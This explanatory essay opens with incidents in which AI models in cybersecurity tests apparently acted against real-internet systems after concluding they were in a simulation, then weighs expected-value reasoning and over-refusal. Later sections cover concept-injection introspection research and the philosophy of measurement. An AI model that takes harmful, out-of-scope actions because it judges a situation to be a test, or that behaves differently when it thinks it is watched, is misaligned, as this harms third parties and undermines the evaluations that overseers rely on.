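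The models' initial mistake is understandable. Cybersecurity tests often contain realistic details, and Anthropic points out that a target's realistic appearance would not be clear evidence that the target was outside the simulation. As tests become more realistic, a realistic appearance becomes weaker evidence of reality. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that it is on the real internet, and a convincing company website is twice as likely there as in a test. Seeing one raises the probability only to about 2%. A cloud account unrelated to the exercise might be a hundred times as likely on the real internet, which would raise the probability to about 50%.

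Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. That caution is justified, since the models faced different tasks and evidence. The research model may have stopped because it was better at judging its situation, because it cared more about real harm, or because the clue it found was unusually clear.

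### Choosing without settling the question

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its surroundings are real. An action it is considering would do harm of 100 if they are, and would bring a benefit of 5 either way. The expected value of acting is

0.1 × (−100) + 5 = −5.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should not act, even though its surroundings are probably a test. To decide, it only needs to know whether the chance that its surroundings are real exceeds the benefit divided by the harm, which here is 5/100, or 5%.

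Mythos 5 had already identified the harm its action would do if the internet was real. With these numbers, it should have proceeded only if it was more than 95% sure that it was in a simulation, and an unfamiliar certificate authority could not justify that confidence. The rule still depends on an accurate probability. If the model had convinced itself that the chance of reality was 0.1%, the same calculation would have given +4.9, which favors publishing the package.

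The agent may also be able to ask someone whether it is in a test. If asking lowers the payoff by 1 and always gets a correct answer, the agent can act in the 90% of cases that are tests and hold back in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. That is better than acting or refusing without asking. In Anthropic's tests, though, the testers would probably have answered "Is this a simulation?" with a sincere but false "yes". A report that the model had reached what looked like a real company would have been more useful, because it would have given them a reason to check the connection.

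Anthropic's published principles for Claude go further than the expected-value rule. cheema quotes the advice that "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real", alongside a request to behave consistently whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. An agent that follows the expected-value rule may behave differently in tests and in deployment, because its estimate of whether it is being tested changes with the cues. An agent that always assumes real consequences avoids this problem, so its test results are a better guide to its behaviour in deployment.

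One objection is that this much caution has drawbacks. If there is only a 1% chance that the situation is real, acting in the example is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 5 = 4, and an agent that refuses a thousand such tasks gives up an expected 4,000. Its developers would also learn less about what it can do, since a cybersecurity test requires actions that would be harmful outside the test. In ordinary use, an agent that treats every doubtful request as dangerous turns away people with legitimate requests. OpenAI therefore measures both unnecessary refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones.

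Refusing to act can also be dangerous. If an alarm has a 10% chance of signalling a real fire, and ignoring a real fire would do 100 units of harm, then ignoring the alarm has an expected harm of 10 units. Evacuating, which does 5 units of harm, is better even though the alarm is probably a drill.

Clear permissions can avoid much of this trade-off. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems they were allowed to attack. A model with such a list could attack the permitted machines at full strength and leave all others alone, without having to judge which machines were real. The testers would still have to make sure the machines on the list were their own.

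## Language models reporting their own internal states

After Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation, Anthropic could check that conclusion against the machines' network connections. A model's statements about its own processing are harder to check. If a model says it is thinking about the sea, someone who sees only the conversation has nothing to compare this with. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by inserting known concepts into the processing of Anthropic's Claude models and asking the models what they noticed. Anthropic had announced the results in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

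A model could give a correct report about its internal state for three reasons:

- It reads the state. Some part of its processing registers that the sea is active, and the report depends on this.
- It infers the state from its own output. The model has just written two sentences about waves and concludes, as any reader could, that it is thinking about the sea.
- It repeats what its training text says about such systems. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it would say so whatever was happening inside it.

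The report is a measurement of the state only in the first case. An experimenter can identify this case by changing the state while keeping the text the same, and counting only reports that come before the change has affected what the model writes.

### Writing a concept into a model

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads this list and adds to the numbers in it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token that could come next. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

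To find the pattern for dust, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. If the list had only three numbers, the activations for dust might be (4, 1, 2) and the average (1, 1, 3). The difference, (3, 0, −1), is the concept vector for dust. Injecting the concept means adding a multiple of this vector at one layer while the model processes unrelated text:

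new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector.

At strength 2, an activation of (0, 5, 1) becomes (6, 5, −1). The words in front of the model do not change.

### Detecting an injected concept

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

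If an experimenter injects "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and the injection may then simply push it into saying "love". To answer "yes" to Lindsey's question, the model has to take the further step of detecting that something unusual is happening. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. A second model graded the answers.

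Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine released models in the study, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. Suppose a model says "yes" in 20% of trials with an injection and never in trials without one. If half of the trials contain an injection, a "yes" means the trial contained one, but a "no" only lowers the probability of an injection from 50% to 44%.

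In Opus 4.1, injection worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and at strengths of 2 and 4. The model usually didn't notice weaker injections. Stronger ones disrupted its output, and it might describe a speck of dust as if it could see it, or produce garbled text. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the concept appeared in its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it said that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

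When the concept was injected in later layers, the model sometimes reported it only after writing it. In one trial it first denied any injection, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey did not count such cases, because the model could have inferred the answer from its own words.

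To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say "yes" more often. Lindsey also checked whether the vector made the model more likely to talk about the concept, and it claimed a detection only as a way to bring the concept up. In this test, Lindsey told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

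The model needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested awareness of that concept.

### Recognising intended words

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell their own words from words that someone else has written for them. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually said, correctly, that the word was an accident.

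Next, he injected the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The model now called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for using it. Neither injecting an unrelated concept nor injecting bread after the answer had this effect. This suggests that the model checks the word against stored activations from before the word appeared, instead of judging its plausibility from the text alone.

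These activations serve as a record of what the model was about to say, and Lindsey had falsified that record. The model relied on it and reached a false conclusion, as the robot would if a flipped bit changed a stored temperature. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the network and absent at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

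### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, claimed that language models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Its evidence was that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts to predict that behaviour. However, a model may predict itself well merely because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model.

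Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing models that were nearly identical. They used 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

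log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability the model assigns to writing the sentence. For the other measure, they asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model reads its own state, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near twin.

After allowing for similarity between models, Song and colleagues found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own probabilities. Models' answers and probabilities both usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 for sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. The result was the same when models chose which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was nonsense and had no right answer.

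Song, Lederman and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of introspection in a later paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Under this definition, a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a weaker definition to saying that a person introspects when they wake up and read a thermometer that someone else used to take their temperature while they slept.

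In one experiment, researchers asked four language models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it, and no better than chance.

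Temperature is difficult for a model to detect because it is applied after the network has computed its scores, and it affects the model's processing only through the words selected. The temperature experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt that a model could detect a concept in its activations. The grammar study is stronger evidence against self-access, because the probabilities it used come from the network's own processing.

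Even so, Lindsey's results are compatible with it. The model can sometimes tell whether he has injected a concept, which someone who reads only the prompt cannot do, because the prompt is the same either way. A model may have access to some of its states but not others.

### Replications and rival mechanisms

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the detection experiment in large open models and found that the models could often detect an injection without identifying the concept. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly, and wrong names came earlier than correct ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection mechanism does not depend on the content of the concept.

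Lindsey's results with random vectors fit this account. These vectors have no known meaning, and he had to make them much stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any of them. It then reported an injection in nine of 100 trials, and the words it named had no visible pattern. But content seems to make some difference, because Opus 4.1 detected and named abstract nouns such as "justice" more successfully than other kinds of concept.

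According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald also investigated a rival explanation called "probability matching". A model with "dust" injected might expect text about dust, find the actual prompt surprising, and conclude that something is wrong. It would then infer the injection from the odd-looking text instead of reading its state directly. The unrelated yes/no questions do not rule this out, because a prompt can seem odd without changing the model's answer to a question about breathing underwater.

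In the same paper, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in its trained role as an assistant. Lindsey had likewise found that models not yet trained as assistants often raised false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

Training can improve the ability further. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a small, seven-billion-parameter model learned to name injected concepts that were not used in the training. Macar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Rivera and Africa in which light training raised detection to up to 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% for new concepts, again without false alarms. Such training resembles calibrating an instrument against a known standard, because the experimenters supply the right answers.

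### Which states can reach a report

Even a well-trained model may be able to report only part of what it represents. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for this part in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

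J = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(activations at this layer).

Combining J with the step that turns final activations into scores gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in the direction for "dust" makes the model more disposed to say "dust" at some point, though not necessarily as the next token. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of points that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

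The researchers split each concept vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its answer by swapping in another concept. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero. Tests with injected thoughts showed a similar pattern.

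The method is designed to find directions that affect the model's output, so some link between the J-space and reports is unavoidable. But it does not guarantee that the other 93% of a concept vector would have so little effect on reports.

A model can also use information that is not in a form it can report. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its lines in about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the J-space while the model did this. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". Their question changed the state they were asking about by putting the length into a form the model could report.

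They then replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties inside the J-space. The model's answer changed to "65", but its line breaks stayed where they were when it continued the text. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French, yet continued it in fluent Spanish. The model used different representations of the language for its report and its writing. A report can therefore accurately reflect the J-space and still misdescribe the information that guides the model's behaviour.

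The J-space also supports language about experience. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its strongest contents, Sonnet 4.5 described its own processing more mechanically. Its descriptions of other people's experiences became more mechanical too, so the effect does not show that the original self-descriptions came from reading an inner state. The model might have been drawing on how people write about experience in general.

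The method can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some states that seem unreportable may just lack a suitable token. The method also lists concepts without showing how they are related.

### Why the experimenter can score the report

The experimenter scores the model's report by comparing it with a log of whether each trial included an injection and which concept was injected. The model has only its activations, which already include any injected vector. To check its answer, it would have to use the same altered network to work out what those activations would have been without the injection. Breuer's theorem does not rule out an apparatus having perfect access to its own state, but whether someone injected a concept is also a fact about the world outside the model.

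Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by claiming to have detected an injected thought, although they had injected nothing. The word it was most likely to name was "elephant", which was already prominent in the J-space while the model read the prompt. The model may have correctly detected the concept in its own state but been wrong that someone had put it there.

An experimenter could tell the model how often its past reports were right, but that figure might not apply elsewhere. Lindsey's 100 control trials would probably not reveal a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. As with GPT-5.2's labels for tests, false alarms this rare could still outnumber correct reports if injections were much rarer than in the experiment.

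The experimenter also can't always tell whether the model's answer is correct. Lindsey points out that a concept vector may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one, so an answer marked wrong could describe something the vector added. With the random vectors, he knew exactly which numbers he had added to the activations but had no correct word to compare the model's answer with.

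## How a gauge or a thermometer can be trusted without an independent check

When Lindsey injected a concept into a model, he kept a log and could compare the model's report with it. Roxanne, a driver in an example that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, has only her fuel gauge. The gauge works, but she has never tested it and has no evidence about it either way. One day it reads "full", and she reasons as follows:

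1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge's reading matches the tank.

She does the same every day, whatever the gauge reads. After a few weeks she has a perfect record of matches and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping, and most philosophers agree that she learns nothing about the gauge this way. The faulty step is harder to identify, because she can see the dial, people do find out how much fuel they have by reading gauges, and the third step follows from the first two.

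Roxanne can't check the gauge against her own figure for the tank, because she takes that figure from the gauge. The two always agree, and would do so even if the gauge were disconnected. A dipstick would have given her a separate figure that might have differed from the gauge's.

The problem does not depend on generalising from many days to all days. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, removes the generalisation by supposing that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single "match" would then prove it reliable. The philosopher Barnett places the fault earlier, at the second step. On his view, nobody should rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. This seems right for a driver who has no idea whether her gauge works. Most drivers do have some idea, though, and they can calculate how a reading should change it.

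### What a "full" reading does to trust in the gauge

Suppose Roxanne is initially 90% sure that the gauge works. If it doesn't, it is stuck at full. The tank is full half the time. Her brother drives or refills the car before each reading, a detail Titelbaum adds so that the readings form no pattern.

A working gauge reads "full" half the time, and a stuck one always does. The probability of a "full" reading is therefore

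0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55,

and after one such reading, the probability that the gauge works is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The reading has made the gauge less trustworthy, because a stuck gauge was more likely to produce it. After ten "full" readings on independent occasions, the probability is

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ / [0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1] ≈ 0.009.

Roxanne's method would by then have given her ten matches out of ten.

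A single reading also changes her other beliefs:

| Claim | Before the reading | After it reads "full" |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge reads "full" and the tank is full | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| The gauge's reading matches the tank | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| The gauge works | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The reading raises the probability of the first claim and lowers the probability of the second, even though the second follows logically from the first. Wright (2012), in *Warrant transmission and entitlement*, calls this "C-lowering" and considers it undeniable that it can happen. C-lowering explains how each of Roxanne's steps can look harmless. The reading does support her belief about the tank, but that support doesn't carry over to what she deduces from it.

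Roger White used the same kind of calculation in 2006 against dogmatism, the view that an experience can justify a belief without any prior reason to trust the experience. If someone seems to see a hand, a real hand becomes more probable, but so does a convincing model of one. The experience therefore can't make her confident that she isn't looking at a model, and White concludes that she needs some prior justification for believing she isn't. The calculation does show that her confidence has to come from somewhere else, but not that it was justified, since Roxanne's 90% is simply the figure she started with.

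Jonathan Weisberg has proposed a general rule against bootstrapping, called No Feedback. Roughly, if someone draws intermediate conclusions from her data and argues from these to a further claim, the claim gains no support unless the data alone would have made it more probable. Roxanne's data are the gauge's readings, and her beliefs about the tank are intermediate conclusions drawn from them. Under the rule, those beliefs can't support the gauge's reliability unless the readings alone would.

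Whether Roxanne can learn anything from the list itself depends on how the gauge might fail. If a faulty needle came to rest on "full" at random half the time, instead of sticking there, any given list of readings would be just as likely from a faulty gauge as from a working one. Roxanne's confidence would then stay at 90% however often she looked.

### Driving the car

She can do better by driving. Suppose the gauge reads "full" at the start of a trip, and she gives odds of nine to one that it works. Suppose also that a faulty needle would wander at random between five marks: empty, a quarter, a half, three quarters and full. She drives 100 miles, which normally uses a quarter of a tank. A working gauge will now read three quarters, and a faulty one has a one in five chance of doing so. If she sees three quarters, the odds that the gauge works rise to 45 to one, or about 98%. If she sees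 half after another 100 miles, they rise to 225 to one.

This time the gauge could have failed the test, because Roxanne's expectation about the tank came from the odometer and what she knows about the car's fuel consumption, both of which she is trusting. She could check the odometer against roadside distance markers, but then she would be trusting the markers and her eyesight. The gauge and the odometer must also be able to go wrong separately, since an electrical fault that moved both would be a common-cause failure.

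Some faulty gauges would still pass. If a gauge always reads a quarter of a tank too high, its reading still falls at the right rate, and Roxanne will discover the error only when the engine stops with the needle at a quarter. A gauge that only counted miles would also pass, until someone siphoned off fuel.

### Investigations that cannot go badly

Titelbaum thinks bootstrapping is a new form of an old mistake, which is to let an investigation count in favour of a claim when it could not have counted against it. He illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. Giacomo talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. It would be absurd for the king to claim that he now has good reason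 to believe the rumour, because he would have heard such stories either way.

Titelbaum calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- at the start, the investigator has no justification for the claim;
- she knows that she will not end up with justification for denying it;
- she knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

Under Bayesian updating, Roxanne can't expect a reading to raise her confidence in the gauge on average, because any result that could raise it has to be balanced by one that could lower it. In the example of the sticking gauge, there is a 55% chance of a "full" reading, which lowers the probability that the gauge works to about 0.82, and a 45% chance of a lower reading, which raises it to 1. The average is 0.55 × 0.818 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.9, the probability she started with.

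Theories of justification that do not use probabilities need another way to exclude no-lose investigations. One way is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. Suppose Roxanne can, and that she finishes a no-lose investigation without justification for thinking the gauge reliable. She would notice this, and since she knows that a reliable gauge would have given her justification, she could infer that the gauge is unreliable. But under the second condition, she will never be justified in believing this. She must therefore end up with justification for thinking the gauge reliable. She could work this out before the first reading, so she would have had that justification from the start, contrary to the first condition.

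### Four accounts of what justifies a belief

Vogel invented Roxanne as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone has checked the process. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable, so reliabilism counts each of her beliefs about the tank as justified, and then her conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Reliabilists usually add that the believer must have no reason for doubt. This condition doesn't rule out her conclusion, because Roxanne has no reason to doubt the gauge, even though she doesn't know whether it works.

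Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends to every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, these include theories that base knowledge on evidence, if they count a dial reading as evidence for someone who knows nothing about the gauge.

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, had already accepted the consequence that Vogel found intolerable. He imagines someone who collects a large sample of beliefs based on the senses, finds that 97% of them are true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. To check a belief that there was a goldfinch outside, for example, the investigator has to use the senses again, by looking out of the window, looking at a photograph, or reading an instrument that has analysed the photograph. Alston calls the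 argument epistemically circular because anyone who uses it already relies on its conclusion in practice. It isn't circular in the ordinary sense, since the conclusion is not among the premises.

He argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeming to see a goldfinch is enough to justify believing in one, provided there is no reason for doubt, then the premises are justified whether or not the investigator has first justified trust in her senses. He thinks it would be arbitrary to require that as well. If an experience also needs a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, it is unclear why the two together wouldn't need a further belief that the combination is reliable. Since these requirements have to stop somewhere, they might as well stop with the experience itself.

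The argument cannot convince someone who really doubts the senses, since that person will not accept the premises. Alston later added the more damaging point that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its practitioners can show that it is by the same method, so the argument doesn't help anyone separate trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. He compared this to offering "a stone instead of bread". This is a large concession, because people usually test gauges to separate the good ones from the bad.

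On the second account, a source can give knowledge only to someone who already knows from another source that it is reliable. Roxanne would have to check the gauge against a dipstick before she could learn anything from it. The same rule applies to the dipstick and to the eyes that read it. Nobody has infinitely many sources, so the checks must eventually return to one already used, and on this account nobody knows anything. Ancient sceptics argued this way, and philosophers call it the problem of the criterion. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, also objects that this account over-intellectualises knowledge. A small child can presumably know that there is a cup on the table without having any view about the reliability of eyesight.

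Crispin Wright tries to keep the demand for an independent check without ending in scepticism. He holds that people are entitled by default to rely on a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence that they are reliable. The fuel gauge is not one of these, so Roxanne must still check it, but she may use her eyes without checking them first. Wright took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared such assumptions to the hinges on which a door turns. Duncan Pritchard has raised the main objection, that Wright shows only that doing without these assumptions would be impractical. A sceptic can agree that inquiry would stop without them and still ask why anyone should think they are true.

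According to the fourth account, coherentism, beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, and no source has to come first. Roxanne's belief that the gauge is reliable supports her beliefs about the tank, and they support it in return. James Van Cleve objects that coherentism makes bootstrapping no harder for her. She can go through the same steps, except that all her beliefs become justified together at the end. He concludes that philosophers should tolerate bootstrapping, because any theory that forbids it will lead to scepticism.

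Some philosophers try to avoid the choice by giving up closure, the principle that whatever follows from justified beliefs is also justified. On Robert Nozick's theory, for example, people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Roxanne would have believed that her gauge was reliable even if it had been broken, so she doesn't know that it is reliable, although she may know that the tank is full. The theory gets this case right, but Vogel found that it also rules out some ordinary knowledge gained by induction.

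The four accounts differ less about Roxanne than about the senses. Proponents of all four can advise her to check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability draws on that same source, and a fuel gauge isn't basic. Van Cleve's dilemma is a problem only when there is no other source to consult.

### Thermometers with nothing to check them against

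Early users of thermometers were close to that position. They could feel that boiling water was hotter than melting ice, but nobody can feel the difference between 40 degrees and 41. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, sets out what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
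3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y.
4. To test the law, we would have to know the values of both X and Y, but we have no way to find X without the law.

An instrument maker could mark the level of the mercury in melting ice and in boiling water and divide the space between into 100 equal parts. The maker would be assuming that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Thermometers made the same way with alcohol and water would match the mercury one at 0 and 100, the points where they were set, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one would read 44 and the water one 26.

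The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc thought he could find the most accurate thermometer fluid by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points in an insulated vessel. The mixture should be exactly halfway between the two temperatures, or 40 degrees on his scale, where water boiled at 80. In 1772 he reported that a mercury thermometer in such a mixture read 38.6, an olive oil thermometer 37.8, an alcohol thermometer 33.7, and a water thermometer 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc thought that nature had provided it for making thermometers.

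De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, whatever its temperature. John Dalton denied this in 1808. On his theory, which treated heat as a fluid called caloric, the true temperature of a mixture was higher than De Luc's figure. René-Just Haüy, who held a different caloric theory, had argued in 1803 that it was lower. If Haüy was right, the mercury thermometer's reading of 38.6 might have been nearer the truth than De Luc's calculated 40. Deciding between the theories would have required a thermometer to measure how much heat water needs at different temperatures.

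A more ambitious theory also failed to justify trusting a thermometer. In 1821 Laplace derived from assumptions about caloric that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is a true measure of temperature, but physicists later gave up caloric.

### Regnault's comparisons

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another in the same circumstances, a requirement he called comparability. He did not try to show that any thermometer was right. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the true temperature is.

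He first varied the glass. These are some of his figures, in degrees Celsius:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury thermometers differ by 0.6 degrees at 150 and by 6.5 at 350, because the glass expands along with the mercury and different glasses expand differently. Mercury thermometers therefore did not share a single standard, and anyone who wanted to use one at high temperatures had to specify the glass.

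Regnault then compared two thermometers filled with air at different densities. At the freezing point, the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. Their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees, even close to 340 degrees. A thermometer filled with a different gas read 2.95 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 degrees, so not every gas could replace air. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

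Unlike Roxanne's tests, these could have failed, because the instruments could have disagreed. Mercury did fail, so Regnault was not conducting a no-lose investigation. He also needed fewer assumptions than De Luc, who had to assume that no heat was lost in mixing and that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. Chang calls the strategy "minimalist overdetermination", in which the investigator determines the same quantity several times with as little theory as possible and sees whether the results agree.

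Regnault still had to assume what Chang calls the principle of single value, which says that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Without it, two thermometers could read 354 and 360.5 in the same bath and both be right. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify the principle, and that people accept it because they cannot regard anything that violates it as real. He allows that such principles might be false. Regnault also had to trust his notebooks, and doubts about all of one's records at once are harder to answer.

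Part of the air in Regnault's apparatus sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, which his own tests had discredited. Chang defends him on the grounds that the tubes held too little air for an error there to matter much, and that mercury thermometers agreed well enough at the tubes' low temperatures. More importantly, the test compared the final readings. If the mercury thermometers had introduced serious errors, for whatever reason, the air thermometers would probably have disagreed.

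Agreement between instruments reveals only errors that differ from one instrument to another. Suppose that air expands unevenly, so that every air thermometer reads 340 when the true temperature is 345. Regnault's instruments would all be five degrees out but would still agree to within a third of a degree. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) says that he had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but had not proved it correct. He was also lucky to get a clear result, since several types of thermometer might have passed while disagreeing with one another, or none might have passed.

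### Using a standard to correct itself

Chang answers the circle with what he calls epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they cannot justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For temperature, the earliest standard was touch. Touch agrees with a simple thermometer about ice and boiling water, which is some reason to trust the thermometer. But if someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermometer shows one steady reading, and most people then trust it over touch, even though touch was their original reason for believing it.

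The boiling point needed a similar correction. Instrument makers used it to set the scale, and their thermometers then showed that water can rise above its usual boiling temperature before it starts to boil. According to NYU's notes, this overheating is easy to prevent, and the steam stays close to the usual boiling temperature even when the water is hotter, so Henry Cavendish recommended exposing the thermometer only to the steam.

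Iteration can also extend a standard beyond the range of the original instrument. In 1837 Claude Pouillet studied temperatures at which mercury freezes and a mercury thermometer is useless. He compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals in which heat produces an electric current. According to NYU's notes, mercury's freezing point was −40.5 degrees by the thermocouple, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. Alcohol thermometers had agreed poorly with mercury ones at higher temperatures, but here they agreed with both the air thermometer and the thermocouple. The three methods rely on the expansion of alcohol, the expansion of air and an electric current, and it is hard to think of an error that would affect them all equally.

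William Thomson took the largest step, with a new temperature standard that grew out of readings from the old one and was then used to judge it. As NYU's notes explain, he wanted a concept of temperature that did not depend on any particular thermometer, and he based it on the theory of heat engines. He used Regnault's observations to put numbers on his first scale in 1848. He and James Joule later tested how well gas thermometers followed the thermodynamic scale he had developed. A nineteenth-century paper, *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with that scale in practice.

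This century-long process differs from Van Cleve's circle because the instruments could have failed to agree at each stage, and sometimes they did. But it does not guarantee that its results approach the truth. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* says that Chang regards coherentism as a philosophy of progress rather than of justification. He can point to thermometers that are more precise, agree better and work over a wider range. This progress does not show a sceptic why the first step was justified, and Chang does not claim that it does.

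### What agreement leaves to convention and theory

Even perfect agreement between air thermometers would not have shown that air expands evenly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there was no fact about which substance expands most evenly until people chose a standard. Two temperature intervals are equal only relative to that choice. Mach used the term "principle of coordination" for a rule that connects a quantity with a way to measure it. Philosophers still call the question of how to justify such rules the problem of coordination.

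We assume that a measuring rod keeps its length when we carry it somewhere else. Hans Reichenbach pointed out that if a force stretched every object in the same proportion, including the rod, no measurement could reveal it. He concluded that the assumption is a rule for using the word "length", and so is neither true nor false. The robot faced the same kind of equivalence when it could not tell an accurate thermometer from one that reads two degrees high. But a room does have a temperature even if the robot cannot find it, whereas Reichenbach denied that there was anything to get wrong about the rod's length.

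Regnault's tests show that the choice is less free than Mach's argument may suggest. Nobody could adopt "the mercury thermometer" as a standard at 350 degrees, because two mercury thermometers can differ by 6.5 degrees at that temperature. Someone could have adopted mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal as the standard, and air would then expand unevenly by definition. That choice would not have contradicted any of Regnault's readings, but it would have complicated the gas laws and tied the meaning of temperature to the products of one glassworks.

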